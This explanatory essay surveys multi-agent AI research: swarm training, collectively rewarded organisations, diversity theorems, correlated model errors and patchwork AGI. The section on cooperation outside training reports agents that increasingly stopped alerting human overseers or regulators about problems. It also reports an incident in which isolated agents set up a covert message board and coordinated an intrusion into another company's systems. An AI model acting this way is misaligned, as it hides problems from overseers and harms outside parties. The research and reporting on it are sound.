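The last term, r_perf, is the score for the final result. The orchestrator earns r_parallel for starting workers, which counteracts serial collapse. This reward alone would encourage it to start many workers with nothing useful to do, so it also earns r_finish according to the share of assigned subtasks that the workers complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training, leaving only r_perf.

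Moonshot also limits the number of critical steps in each attempt, which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest worker in each round. Suppose the orchestrator plans for 2 steps, three workers take 10, 12 and 20 steps, and the orchestrator finishes in 3. Only 25 of the 47 steps are critical, so the job runs 1.9 times as fast as it would in sequence. If the same work were split evenly, at 14 steps per worker, only 19 steps would be critical and the job would run 2.5 times as fast. The orchestrator therefore gains by dividing work evenly, but adding workers does not help unless it shortens the longest job.

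Moonshot reported that the trained swarm was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent and raised the score on BrowseComp, the web research test, from 60.6% to 78.4%. Much of that increase probably came from having more room in the context windows. Moonshot also reported that a single K2.5 agent that cleared its context window when it became too full scored 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the swarm.

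Freezing the workers also limits what the group can learn. If a worker often omits important details from its results, the orchestrator can learn to ask for them, but the worker never learns to include them. The workers don't learn to help each other either, because they communicate only with the orchestrator.

Kimi K2.6 kept the same two tools and raised the maximum number of workers from 100 to 300. Moonshot published the weights of these models, which have learned to divide up work, but not the software that runs the workers, which is part of its hosted product. Bhabra's company, Doubleword, wrote its own version of that software and used it with K2.6 to search 512 files of code for security flaws. The swarm used 5.6 million tokens and cost about $6.70. A single Claude Opus agent was stopped after about 7% of the code. It was on course to use roughly 300 million tokens and cost $300, because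 it reread its growing transcript at every step.

This is an exception, since groups usually use more tokens than single agents. But the two systems ran on different models, and Bhabra does not compare how many real flaws each found. Doubleword also sells the kind of computation that swarms use.

### Avalon-M1: training every agent together

The company General Reasoning trained all the members of its groups, using a method it calls reinforcement learning from collective rewards. Its model, Avalon-M1-Mini, has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them on each token. The engineers first trained it on 38,374 examples generated by another model, GLM-5.2, and then gave it practice in 147 simulated work environments, including software projects, financial trading and scientific research. Each attempt at a task goes as follows:

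1. The training system chooses a task and sets a limit of zero to eight specialists. A fifth of the attempts have a limit of zero, so the model also practises working alone.
2. One copy of the model acts as chief executive (CEO). It plans the organisation, hires specialists and writes a description of each one's role. All of them run on the same weights.
3. The agents work in parallel. They share files, post in channels, send each other direct messages and can read the full record of what any colleague has done.
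4. The attempt ends when the CEO submits an answer, the environment stops the task or the time runs out. The time limit was two hours at the start of training and just over five hours at the end.
5. The training procedure adds up the rewards that all the agents earned and compares the total with the totals from other attempts at the same task, usually 16 in all. It then applies the difference, called the advantage, to every token that every agent wrote.

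Leaving out scaling, the advantage of attempt i is

A_i = R_i − (average R over all the attempts), where R_i = Σ_k Σ_t r_{i,k,t}

Here r_{i,k,t} is the reward that agent k earned at token t. If the attempts pass 60 tests on average and one organisation passes 75, every agent in that organisation gets an advantage of +15, including any that did nothing.

The time limit gives the agents a reason to work in parallel. Without it, a single agent that eventually reached the same score as a group would receive the same reward. With a deadline, a group can get a higher reward by finishing more of the work, provided working in parallel saves more time than planning and messaging take. This only works if unfinished tasks can receive partial credit, so Zarov and colleagues concentrated on tasks such as trading, or writing software that has to pass many tests.

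They also penalised organisations that hired fewer specialists than the limit allowed. Like Moonshot's reward for starting workers, this penalty discourages the model from going back to working alone, so the fact that it hires specialists is not evidence that teams were useful.

### What Avalon-M1 gained from working as a group

The average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% before reinforcement learning to 51.8% after 200 training steps. This average includes scores from when the model worked alone, so only part of the rise can come from better teamwork.

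Zarov and colleagues compared the trained model in four arrangements to isolate the benefit of teamwork. The first was a single agent, and the second was an organisation with up to eight specialists. The third was a single agent that had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the organisation. In the fourth, eight agents worked independently and another copy of the model chose among their answers.

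| Benchmark | Single agent | Organisation | Single agent, same tokens | Eight independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (mathematical proofs) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| DRACO-Internal (research reports) | 50.5% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 50.4% |
| BrowseComp-Internal (web research) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
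| FrontierFinance (financial analysis) | 38.1% | 42.5% | 43.7% | 41.7% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 49.4% | 50.5% | 56.4% | 48.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, hard tasks (repairing software) | 27.5% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| Average of all 14 benchmarks tested in every arrangement | 52.2% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 55.5% |

The organisation raised the proof score from 23.8% to 39.0%, but a single agent with the same number of tokens as the organisation scored 38.8%. Across the 11 benchmarks on which the organisation beat the ordinary single agent, the single agent with extra tokens achieved about four fifths of the organisation's gain. Across all 14 benchmarks, including those on which the organisation did worse, it achieved about nine tenths of the average gain.

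The organisation kept a clear lead over both alternatives on JobBench, where agents could divide the work and had to combine the parts. Independent agents did better at web research, because often at least one of eight attempts found the answer and the selecting model could identify it.

Organisations did not improve coding results overall, and the score on Terminal-Bench fell by almost seven points. On the software repairs, a limit of two specialists raised the score to 35.3%, but a limit of eight lowered it to 23.5%. The score on proofs was also highest with a smaller team, at 45.2% with up to four specialists. Training had therefore not taught the CEO to ignore specialists it did not need, which is unsurprising because the reward penalised unfilled places.

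The organisation's main advantage was speed. It reached its average score about three times as fast as the single agent with the same number of tokens, and nearly twice as fast as the independent agents. A proof took it 48 minutes, compared with 132 for the single agent. To exclude delays caused by busy servers, Zarov and colleagues calculated these times by assuming that every agent writes 50 tokens a second and adding the measured time for its tools. A single agent has to write all its tokens one after another, but on most of the benchmarks only 26% to 50% of the organisation's tokens were on its longest chain of dependent work.

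Very short tasks end before an organisation can make up the time it spends hiring. On the medical questions, which take under three minutes, the organisation was three times slower than an ordinary single agent. On EdgeBench, a set of research and engineering problems with a 12-hour limit, organisations with up to two or four specialists overtook the single agent after about 24 minutes. They finished at 19.2% and 19.8%, a small lead over the single agent's 18.5%. Organisations with up to eight specialists finished slightly behind the single agent.

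Models that had not trained in this set-up mostly did worse as an organisation than alone. Avalon-M1-Mini gained an average of 3.6 points across 16 benchmarks, while Nemotron 3 Super, which Nvidia had trained from the same base model, lost 2.7 and Inkling Small, a larger model, lost 5.2. This is good evidence that training matters, but the other models may have struggled more with unfamiliar software than with cooperation. General Reasoning also lacked the resources to train a comparable model only as a single agent, so its results cannot show whether training for teamwork produces a better system than using the same computation to train one agent.

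### Hierarchy and peer review

The organisations changed their structure during training. At first, every specialist usually reported to the CEO. Later, CEOs increasingly hired a lead, typically a "Lead Engineer". In software projects, leads rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. Other specialists read the lead's record 15 times as often as another colleague's, and the CEO relied on it to follow the team's progress.

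Unlike typical managers, these leads used tools for production twice as often as the other specialists did, and only 6.5% of their tool calls were for coordination, compared with 31% for the others. Zarov and colleagues compare the arrangement to the "surgical team" that Frederick Brooks described in *The Mythical Man-Month*, in which one programmer writes the central code and the others support that work. The share of plans that divided a program into separate components fell from 71% to 36%, while the share with one main builder, supported by testers and reviewers, rose from 22% to 49%.

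A hierarchy reduces the time agents spend communicating. If every pair of agents in a team of n has to stay in contact, and each contact takes a fraction c of an agent's time, each agent spends c(n − 1) of its time on coordination. In a reporting tree the average is only 2c(n − 1)/n, because a tree has n − 1 links and each link occupies two agents. Going from two agents to nine would multiply coordination time per agent by eight in the fully connected team but by only 1.8 in the tree. The share of working time that the organisations spent on coordination rose by a factor of 2.5, from 12% to 30%, which is much closer to the increase for the tree.

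Agents also checked each other's work more often. The share of organisations in which at least one agent reviewed a colleague's work and gave a verdict rose from 40% to 67%. The most useful reviews identified a specific bug or counterexample. The share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10% to nearly 60%.

It is hard to say how much of this the agents invented, because the software gave every organisation a CEO from the start and the underlying model's training data included a great deal about how companies work. The researchers also did not test how much the leads or the reviews improved the results. Hierarchies can form without training agents to cooperate. Zarov and colleagues cite a test by Anthropic in which 100 copies of Claude Opus 5.5, equipped only with messaging tools, settled into two tiers while formalising mathematics.

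### Cooperation outside the training tasks

Rewarding agents for a shared result did not make them more cooperative in general. In a game called the stag hunt, each of eight agents could choose a small guaranteed payoff or a larger one that required at least six of them to cooperate. The share that cooperated fell from 98% early in training to 56% at the end. In their reasoning, the agents expressed more concern that others would not cooperate, but not more self-interest. In a game where agents contributed to a common fund, contributions rose and then fell sharply during training. When agents could punish those who gave too little, contributions stayed at 94% to 97% throughout.

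The changes in how agents reported problems to people are more worrying. Zarov and colleagues tested successive versions of the model in three simulated situations, with 30 runs per version in each. In one, agents could take control away from a human committee, but none of the 2,400 agents did. However, the share of runs in which at least one agent raised a concern with an independent inspector fell from 100% at step 50 to at most 7% from step 100 onwards.

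In another scenario, other agents pressed the tested agents to join a cyberattack to get credit for a task they could not solve. The tested agents never joined, but the share of runs in which one of them alerted the human evaluators fell from 77% to zero. The scenario was based on a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, set up a message board during a test and coordinated an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems without any of them alerting a human.

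Results were less consistent in the third situation, in which agents played engineers. At every stage of training, at least 99% of them refused to sign a falsified safety report, but the share who also told the regulator fell from 68% to about 37%, recovered to 68% and ended at 53%. The final figure is not significantly different from the starting one.

Zarov and colleagues call this pattern "insularity". In most cases the agents still recognised the problem and considered telling somebody, but they increasingly dealt with it only by refusing to take part, possibly because training rewarded work inside the organisation and never rewarded reporting problems to anyone outside it. General Reasoning plans to test this explanation by rewarding agents for reporting problems to people. Without a comparable model trained alone, there is no way to tell whether the shared reward caused the decline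 or ordinary reinforcement learning would have done the same.

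## When a group can exceed its best member

Training can make agents more cooperative, but even a perfectly cooperative group may do no better than its strongest member working alone. For the group to do better, its members must differ in ways that help with the task, and the benefit of those differences must outweigh the overhead of coordination. Researchers have long studied both conditions in human groups and simple simulations, and more recently in language models.

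### Hong and Page's simulation

Suppose an organisation tests 1,000 capable applicants and can hire 20. Hong and Page (2004) argue in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that 20 applicants picked at random can sometimes do better than the 20 with the highest scores.

The simulation uses a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. The agents search for a high value, and each has three step sizes between 1 and 12. An agent with the steps 1, 4 and 11 checks the point one place ahead and moves there if its value is higher. It then tries four places ahead, then eleven, and repeats the cycle until none of its steps leads to an improvement. The next agent starts where the last one stopped, and the group stops only when no member can find a better point.

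In one run, the best of the 1,320 possible agents reached an average value of 87.3 alone, and the worst reached 84.3. Working together, the ten best agents reached 93.2 and ten random agents reached 94.7, both much higher than any single agent. The random group did better even though its members were individually weaker. Over 50 runs, the groups of best agents averaged 92.6 and the random groups averaged 94.5.

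The best agents lost because they were too similar. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the simulation with groups of nine. On one of the circles they reported, all nine of the best agents had the steps 4 and 12, and the group had only five of the twelve possible step sizes, while nine random agents would have about eleven on average. The best agents could therefore get stuck at any point higher than the five points they could step to from it, while a typical random group would get stuck only at a point higher than about eleven such points.

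Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which rests on these assumptions:

- An agent never makes a solution worse, and running the same agent again changes nothing.
- No agent always finds the best solution.
- Whenever the group has not yet found the best solution, at least one agent in the population can improve on the current one.
- One agent is better on average than all the others.

Under these conditions, a large enough random group will outperform an equally large group of the best performers from a much larger pool.

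### Thompson's criticism and the replies

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), calls the theorem trivial. If each face of a die stands for a different agent, fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six agents, and the assumptions guarantee that such a group finds the best solution. Picking the best fifty agents from 10,000 rolls will almost certainly give fifty copies of the top agent, which by assumption do no better than one copy. The theorem therefore adds little to its assumptions. Thompson also argues that it has no bearing on hiring, because an employer cannot clone applicants.

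AI developers can clone their agents, so running fifty copies of the best model is an ordinary choice. Copies of a language model make different attempts and can build on each other's results, as AIRA₂'s eight workers did, so the assumption that copies add nothing fits them poorly.

Thompson also argued that the random group in the simulation won because it was random, not because it was diverse. Groups with the highest possible diversity score did worse than the median of 200 random groups. But Hong and Page's score compares steps position by position, so it counts agents with steps (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different even though they have the same steps. Groups that Grim and colleagues assembled to cover as many step sizes as possible clearly outperformed random ones. Daniel Singer's *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) also defends the original interpretation.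 *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* dismisses most of Thompson's objections as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but finds the discussion of randomisation valuable. The coverage result seems to settle this dispute in favour of diversity.

A more serious problem is that the "best" agents in the simulation are not experts. Because the values are random, an agent that does well on one circle is no more likely than any other to do well on the next. Grim and colleagues made the problems more regular by setting random values only at intervals and drawing straight lines between them. Ability then carried over between problems, and the group of best performers won narrowly once the intervals averaged more than about four points. Random groups regained the lead when the agents could have a wider range of step sizes. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity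 may sometimes beat ability, but that models like Hong and Page's cannot reliably show when.

Language models resemble the experts in this respect, since a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Choosing the strongest model therefore probably helps more than choosing the strongest agent did in the original simulation.

Differences between members are not enough to make a group more accurate. When a group averages its forecasts, its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose a company's revenue will be $100 million and two models forecast $104 million and $106 million. Their average is off by $5 million. If the first model had forecast $94 million, the average would have been exactly right. If it had forecast $130 million, the models would have differed far more, but their average would have been off by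 $18 million. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) makes the general point that more diversity does not guarantee a smaller error unless ability stays the same.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies may share many weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, where each question had three wrong options, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a larger leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

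Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same base architecture, but on the larger leaderboard each factor added only about seven percentage points. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. If that trend continues, developers will find it harder to assemble a varied group as models improve.

Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and good models may agree on an answer marked wrong because it is right. This could explain part of the trend toward more agreement among more accurate models, since faulty keys account for a larger share of the "errors" of a model that makes few real ones.

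Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

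The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. But Kohli identified the best judge after seeing the results. Qwen3-32B was best on the first set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second, so a user who had to choose one judge in advance might have done worse. Kohli also treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed. Some of the models' shared errors may therefore be reasonable interpretations.

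Even when models from different families make less similar errors, the practical benefit can be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is r, the rate at which both accept the same one is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

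Across 15 open-weight models, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model in a pair accepts 20% of false claims, the same reduction would lower the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. But if the model from the other family accepts 25%, that share is 9.5%, and most of the benefit disappears.

The measured benefit of pairing models from different families was similarly small. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, both models accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another kind, the rate was slightly higher for models from different families. A developer choosing a second model to catch the first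 one's errors should therefore care at least as much about its accuracy as about its family.

An average correlation also does not show how many questions every member of a group gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) calculates the most a group could gain if it always chose a member with the right answer. This maximum is the share of questions that the best model gets wrong minus the share that every model gets wrong. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, every model failed on the same 5.2% of questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, at least one of 52 models was right on each of the 130 questions that all of them had answered. But GPQA-Diamond offers four options per question, so if 52 people had guessed at random, at least one would almost certainly have been right on each question too. The result means that a group could improve on its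 best member, but it does not show that the models have complementary knowledge.

### Whether models have the same ideas

Many tasks have no single right answer, and on these a group needs a variety of ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave models 100 open-ended requests, collected 50 answers to each request from each model, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where identical texts score 1. In 79% of cases, the similarity between answers from the same model averaged above 0.8. Between answers from different models, it averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

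Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, question the similarity scale. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they score fairly high even if their ideas differ. In their tests, 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. Neither study compared the models with people answering the same requests, so it is hard to say whether the models are unusually repetitive.

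The metaphors for time are easier to interpret because they do not depend on a similarity score. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 from 15 newer models, and 80.5% included a river. Others compared time to a sculptor, a pickpocket or a glacier, and many of these came from answers that offered several metaphors. The researchers also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, so an orchestrator might get more varied ideas from its workers by giving them better instructions.

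### The case for many different models

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo argue that deep scientific breakthroughs are more likely to come from diverse groups of AI agents than from one superintelligent model. They expect diverse groups to search more widely, avoid settling too early on a promising but wrong idea, and let some members take risks while others check the evidence. Daniel Singer also contributed to the defence of Hong and Page.

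Their example of settling too early is the long dispute over stomach ulcers. An influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and most researchers blamed excess acid. A few continued to investigate bacteria and eventually proved the majority wrong. If every researcher had weighed the early evidence the same way, they might all have abandoned the correct theory.

Singer and Garzino Demo propose three ways to make a group of agents more diverse: make each agent's choice of words more random, instruct agents to reason from different perspectives, or use models with different training data and architectures. They consider the last the deepest kind of diversity. They do not count a mixture-of-experts network as a diverse group, because its experts share their training objective and blind spots. They also think it is not enough to tell one model to criticise itself, since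 it will usually miss the errors it missed the first time. This is hard to reconcile with their second proposal, because an "economist" and a "political theorist" running on one model also share its gaps. Such instructions can still help if the model has relevant knowledge it would not otherwise use.

The argument is plausible, but it relies heavily on Hong and Page's theorem, which gives no definite result for groups of ordinary size. The historical examples are all successes, and the researchers in such cases often had different evidence as well as different ways of thinking. Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images gave Watson and Crick information about DNA that they could not have got by reasoning differently. Language models trained on much the same public text start with less varied evidence, and the measurements of shared errors suggest that a different developer or architecture makes only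 a modest difference. But most of those measurements compared Transformers, so a group that included a very different kind of system might share fewer weaknesses.

Singer and Garzino Demo also expect AI groups to avoid most of the problems that disagreement causes in human groups, leaving a computational burden that is "manageable, often negligible". Agents have no personal rivalries, but the experiments on planning in Minecraft show that coordination can still have serious drawbacks.

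### Collective intelligence in human groups

If coordination matters, a group's performance should depend on more than its members' intelligence. Anita Woolley and colleagues tested this in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). They assigned 699 people to groups of two to five to work on tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and making moral judgements. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. One statistical factor explained more than 40% of the variation in performance, much as a general factor explains part of the variation in individual intelligence tests. This group factor was only weakly related to the average or highest intelligence of the members. It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions and took turns speaking more equally.

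Later researchers disputed both the factor and its explanation. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from several studies in 2017 and found only weak support for a general factor. The same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three experiments with 312 people in which individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. They found no benefit from equal turn-taking. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and again found a general factor. How a group worked together predicted its score on that factor better than its members' skills did.

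The larger analysis makes it likely that good collaboration matters for people, but it does not show that individual ability is unimportant. The results may not carry over to AI groups, since agents do not interrupt each other or read facial expressions. Researchers could still use the method by giving the same group of agents many different tasks and testing whether success on some predicts success on others. This would help separate a general ability to cooperate from skill at one benchmark.

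### The best size of a group

*Organizing Intelligence* puts both conditions into one economic model. In its main example, Imas and colleagues give each worker a skill in coding, a skill in writing and a coordination score c. A coder has skills (9, 1), a writer has (1, 9), and both have a c of 0.75. A group's competence L is the harmonic mean of its average skills:

L = 2 / (1/average coding skill + 1/average writing skill)

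The harmonic mean stays low when either skill is low, just as a well-written program is of little use if nobody can understand its manual. A coder with skills of (9, 1) has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8, and so does a writer with skills of (1, 9). An equal mixture of coders and writers has average skills of (5, 5) and a competence of 5, nearly three times that of any member.

The output per member of a group of m workers is then

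L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The middle factor represents the gain from dividing the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The last factor represents the cost of coordinating more people, after allowing for what they gain from each other's work. If c is below 1, this cost eventually outweighs the gain. Output per member is highest when

m = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1

When c is 0.75, the best group size is six. Twelve coders and writers produce 165.3 units in two mixed groups of six but 158.9 in one group of twelve. The best size rises to 16.5 when c is 0.9 and to 174 when c is 0.99. When c is 1 or more, there is no best size, because each additional member raises output per member. Above 1, output per member can grow without limit.

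Better coordination makes larger groups worthwhile, while greater competence multiplies output by the same factor in a group of any size and so leaves the best size unchanged. A person with weak skills can therefore still be valuable if they coordinate well. A coordinator with skills of only (1, 1) and a c of 0.97 would rank last on a test of individual skill and produce about 2.4 units alone. When two such people join the twelve specialists, forming two groups of seven, total output rises from 165.3 to 182.0, or more than eight units for each coordinator.

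Imas and colleagues describe these results as scenarios that follow from their assumptions, not forecasts. They chose 1.75 for illustration and call the output formula a little "ad hoc". The example is useful for seeing how difference and coordination interact, but a developer cannot use it to decide how many agents to run.

### What this implies for copies of one model

Copies of a model may eventually coordinate much better than people. People have limited attention, cannot put all their knowledge into words, and have careers and interests of their own. Copies share the same weights, can pass on their complete working notes, and can pursue one objective. However, Imas and colleagues consider today's AI systems fairly poor at coordination, and they cite work in which adding agents gave roughly half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer. Passing on complete notes also takes computation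 and fills the recipient's context window. Whether copies will ever reach a c above 1 is an open empirical question.

But copies cannot complement each other's skills as coders and writers do, because a group of copies has the same average skills as each member. The table applies the formula to an AI model whose skills of (3, 3) make it more competent than any individual person in the example.

| Group | Competence | Coordination (c) | Best size | Output per member |
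|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coders only | 1.8 | 0.75 | 6 | 5.0 |
| Coders and writers | 5 | 0.75 | 6 | 13.8 |
| Copies of the AI model | 3 | 0.75 | 6 | 8.3 |
| Copies with better coordination | 3 | 0.95 | 34 | 13.7 |

If the copies coordinate as well as people do, they perform worse than the mixed human group, even though each copy would outperform each person. To match the mixed group's output per member, the copies need a c of about 0.95 and a group of 34. Better coordination can therefore make up for a lack of complementary skills, at least in this formula.

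It can do so only because the formula treats a weakness as a slower rate of production. If a model's writing skill were zero, the harmonic mean would also be zero, and a million perfectly coordinated copies would produce nothing. More copies would therefore not fill a gap such as GPT-5's in long-term memory storage, which matters because AGI requires a full range of abilities.

A group of different models could fill such a gap if one member had the missing ability. But the benefit depends on how different the models' strengths are. Two models with skills of (6, 5) and (5, 6) each have a competence of 5.45 alone and 5.5 together, a gain of less than 1%. Leading general models may be more like this pair than like the coder and the writer, since they tend to be good at many of the same things and make many of the same mistakes. A mixed group is more likely to be worth the extra coordination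 if some of its members are specialists.

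## General intelligence from networks and markets of agents

A developer can deliberately choose agents with complementary skills, such as coding and writing. On an open network, agents might also find and hire each other for jobs that no company had planned as a whole. Some researchers therefore think AGI could first appear as an ability of a network that nobody designed as one system, and in which each agent would fail a test for AGI.

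### Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed an early version of this idea, called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. A service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and delivers the result. The collection is "comprehensive" because it includes services that develop new services. If a user needs something that no service can do, the development services gather data, train a new system, test it and add it to the collection. No single service has to be general, because the collection can keep expanding.

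Drexler also separated learning from competence, which people tend to assume must go together in an intelligent machine because a person learns a job and then does it. In CAIS, the development process does the learning, and the service it produces may never learn anything more. A service's inability to store new memories would therefore not be a serious obstacle, as long as developers or other services could quickly supply an updated version.

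Drexler wrote before today's large language models, and one general model now does many of the jobs that separate services would do under CAIS. But companies sell these models as services and use them to develop newer ones, so part of his account remains accurate.

### The patchwork hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues apply similar reasoning to agents that run on language models. They start from the observation that agents have uneven skills and differ in their strengths. Some of these differences come from tools or private data, and others from the harness, the software built around the model. A harness for legal work, for example, may include a lawyer's procedures, which help with contracts but get in the way of other tasks. Two agents can therefore have complementary skills even if they run on the same model.

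An agent that cannot do part of a job would pass that part to the agent with the best skills or tools for it. If no agent could do it, the agents would divide it further or work on it together. Through many such exchanges, the network might come to handle every task that people routinely do. This could happen gradually as useful agents accumulate, or suddenly if someone releases an orchestrator that is much better at matching agents to tasks. Tomašev and colleagues think it could even happen without an orchestrator, if agents can look up each other's skills and buy what they need.

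Agents from different companies also need a common way to exchange requests. Connecting 100 agents to 100 tools could take 10,000 pieces of software, one for each pair, but a shared standard reduces this to 200, one for each agent and each tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, standardises how agents connect to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from 2025, standardises how agents connect to each other. An agent publishes a description of its skills, and others can send it tasks and receive the results. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that such standards may contribute as much to general ability as improvements in the agents themselves. However, a messaging standard cannot guarantee that an agent performs as well as its description claims.

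Most tasks do not need the best general model, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Tomašev and colleagues expect this demand to support countless specialised agents. Even if the best models become much cheaper, they argue, a specialist may still be slightly cheaper. AGI would then be a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents rather than a single product. However, the price advantage disappears if finding the specialist, explaining the task and checking the result costs more than the specialist saves. Tomašev and colleagues accept that the network will stay sparse if agents remain expensive to deploy.

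### How to recognise a patchwork AGI

A network of agents has no release date, so it can't be tested before release like a new model. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across enough kinds of task to count as general. They would track the hardest tasks that the best groups complete and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They would also look for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

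A group can pass this test merely because each member has different tools, like the four agents that produced a financial report. The fairer comparison is still with a single agent that has all the tools and as much computation as the group. Clusters are weaker evidence, because agents can exchange many messages without achieving anything.

### Objections to the hypothesis

Critics of Drexler's proposal argued that one integrated agent would be faster and simpler than a collection of services. It would not have to explain each task to another system and wait for the answer, and developers could train all its abilities together. Anthropic's experiment with divided facts supports the critics, since a single agent with all the facts chose correctly far more often than most of the groups.

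Sometimes nobody can give one agent all the facts. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy uses is scattered among many people, and that no central planner could collect it. Hospitals, banks and rival companies will not hand all their data to one agent, however capable it is, so some work will have to pass between agents with different owners. This is a good reason to expect networks of agents, but a weaker reason to expect AGI to appear in one first, because people work under the same restrictions and AGI only has to match people.

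Progress in single models has also weakened one of the hypothesis's premises. Tomašev and colleagues supported their claim that models have patchy skills partly by noting that most had time horizons of less than three hours on software tasks. The best models have since far exceeded that figure. As a single agent becomes more capable, it needs a partner's skills less often, and one model becomes more likely to reach AGI before a network does. Delegation also cannot make up for a weakness that every model shares. The argument about cost is still sound, but it mainly concerns how people will use general AI once it exists.

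A third difficulty is that the network may include people. A company whose staff use AI can already do nearly everything people do, so counting it as AGI would make the term almost meaningless. Tomašev and colleagues concede that human help arguably trivialises the idea. They would still count a network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives, coordinated the work and hired people only for narrow expert tasks or physical jobs. That seems too generous when the expert task is the hardest part of the job. Agents that hand a person every problem they cannot solve still lack the ability to solve those problems, even if they are good at finding help. Physical jobs are a more reasonable exception, since most definitions of AGI concern cognitive tasks.

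### A market with bankruptcies

Markets are one way to organise agents without a central plan. In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for the right to act. All the agents ran on the same frozen language model and differed mainly in their prompts, which told them when to offer their services and what to do. At each step, the highest bidder among the willing agents acted, paid its bid to the agent that acted before it and kept any reward its action earned.

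Suppose a planner bids 2, a solver bids 5 and a checker bids 6, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 to the market and receives 5 from the solver, for a profit of 3. The solver pays 5 and receives 6, for a profit of 1. The checker pays 6 and collects the reward, for a profit of 4. If the answer is wrong, the checker loses 6. Checkers that often pay for bad work run out of money, and those that act only after good work survive. Over time, solvers therefore earn more by doing good work. The payments offer a solution to the credit assignment problem without a central judge of who contributed what.

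Agents also paid regular rent and left the market when their wealth fell below zero. The system then added revised versions of failed agents and variations on rich ones. Each new agent received a bid slightly above its rivals' bids, so it won its first auction and was tested at least once.

The agents were deliberately weak. In mathematics, each could write only about 128 tokens at a time. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, training raised the group's accuracy from 15.9% to an average of 43.9%. Qi and colleagues emphasise their best run, which reached 57.0%. A single agent using the same model without the length limit scored 51.9%, higher than the market's average.

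The market did better at financial research, where each agent had only one of four tools. It averaged 52.5%, while a single agent with all four tools scored 45.0%. But unrestricted agents that improved by sharing experience reached 50.0%, so much of the market's advantage may have come from practice. The market also beat a single unrestricted agent by about 9% at finding efficient ways to run a neural network on a chip. In each case the group solved problems that its restricted members could not, but it did not always beat the same model without restrictions.

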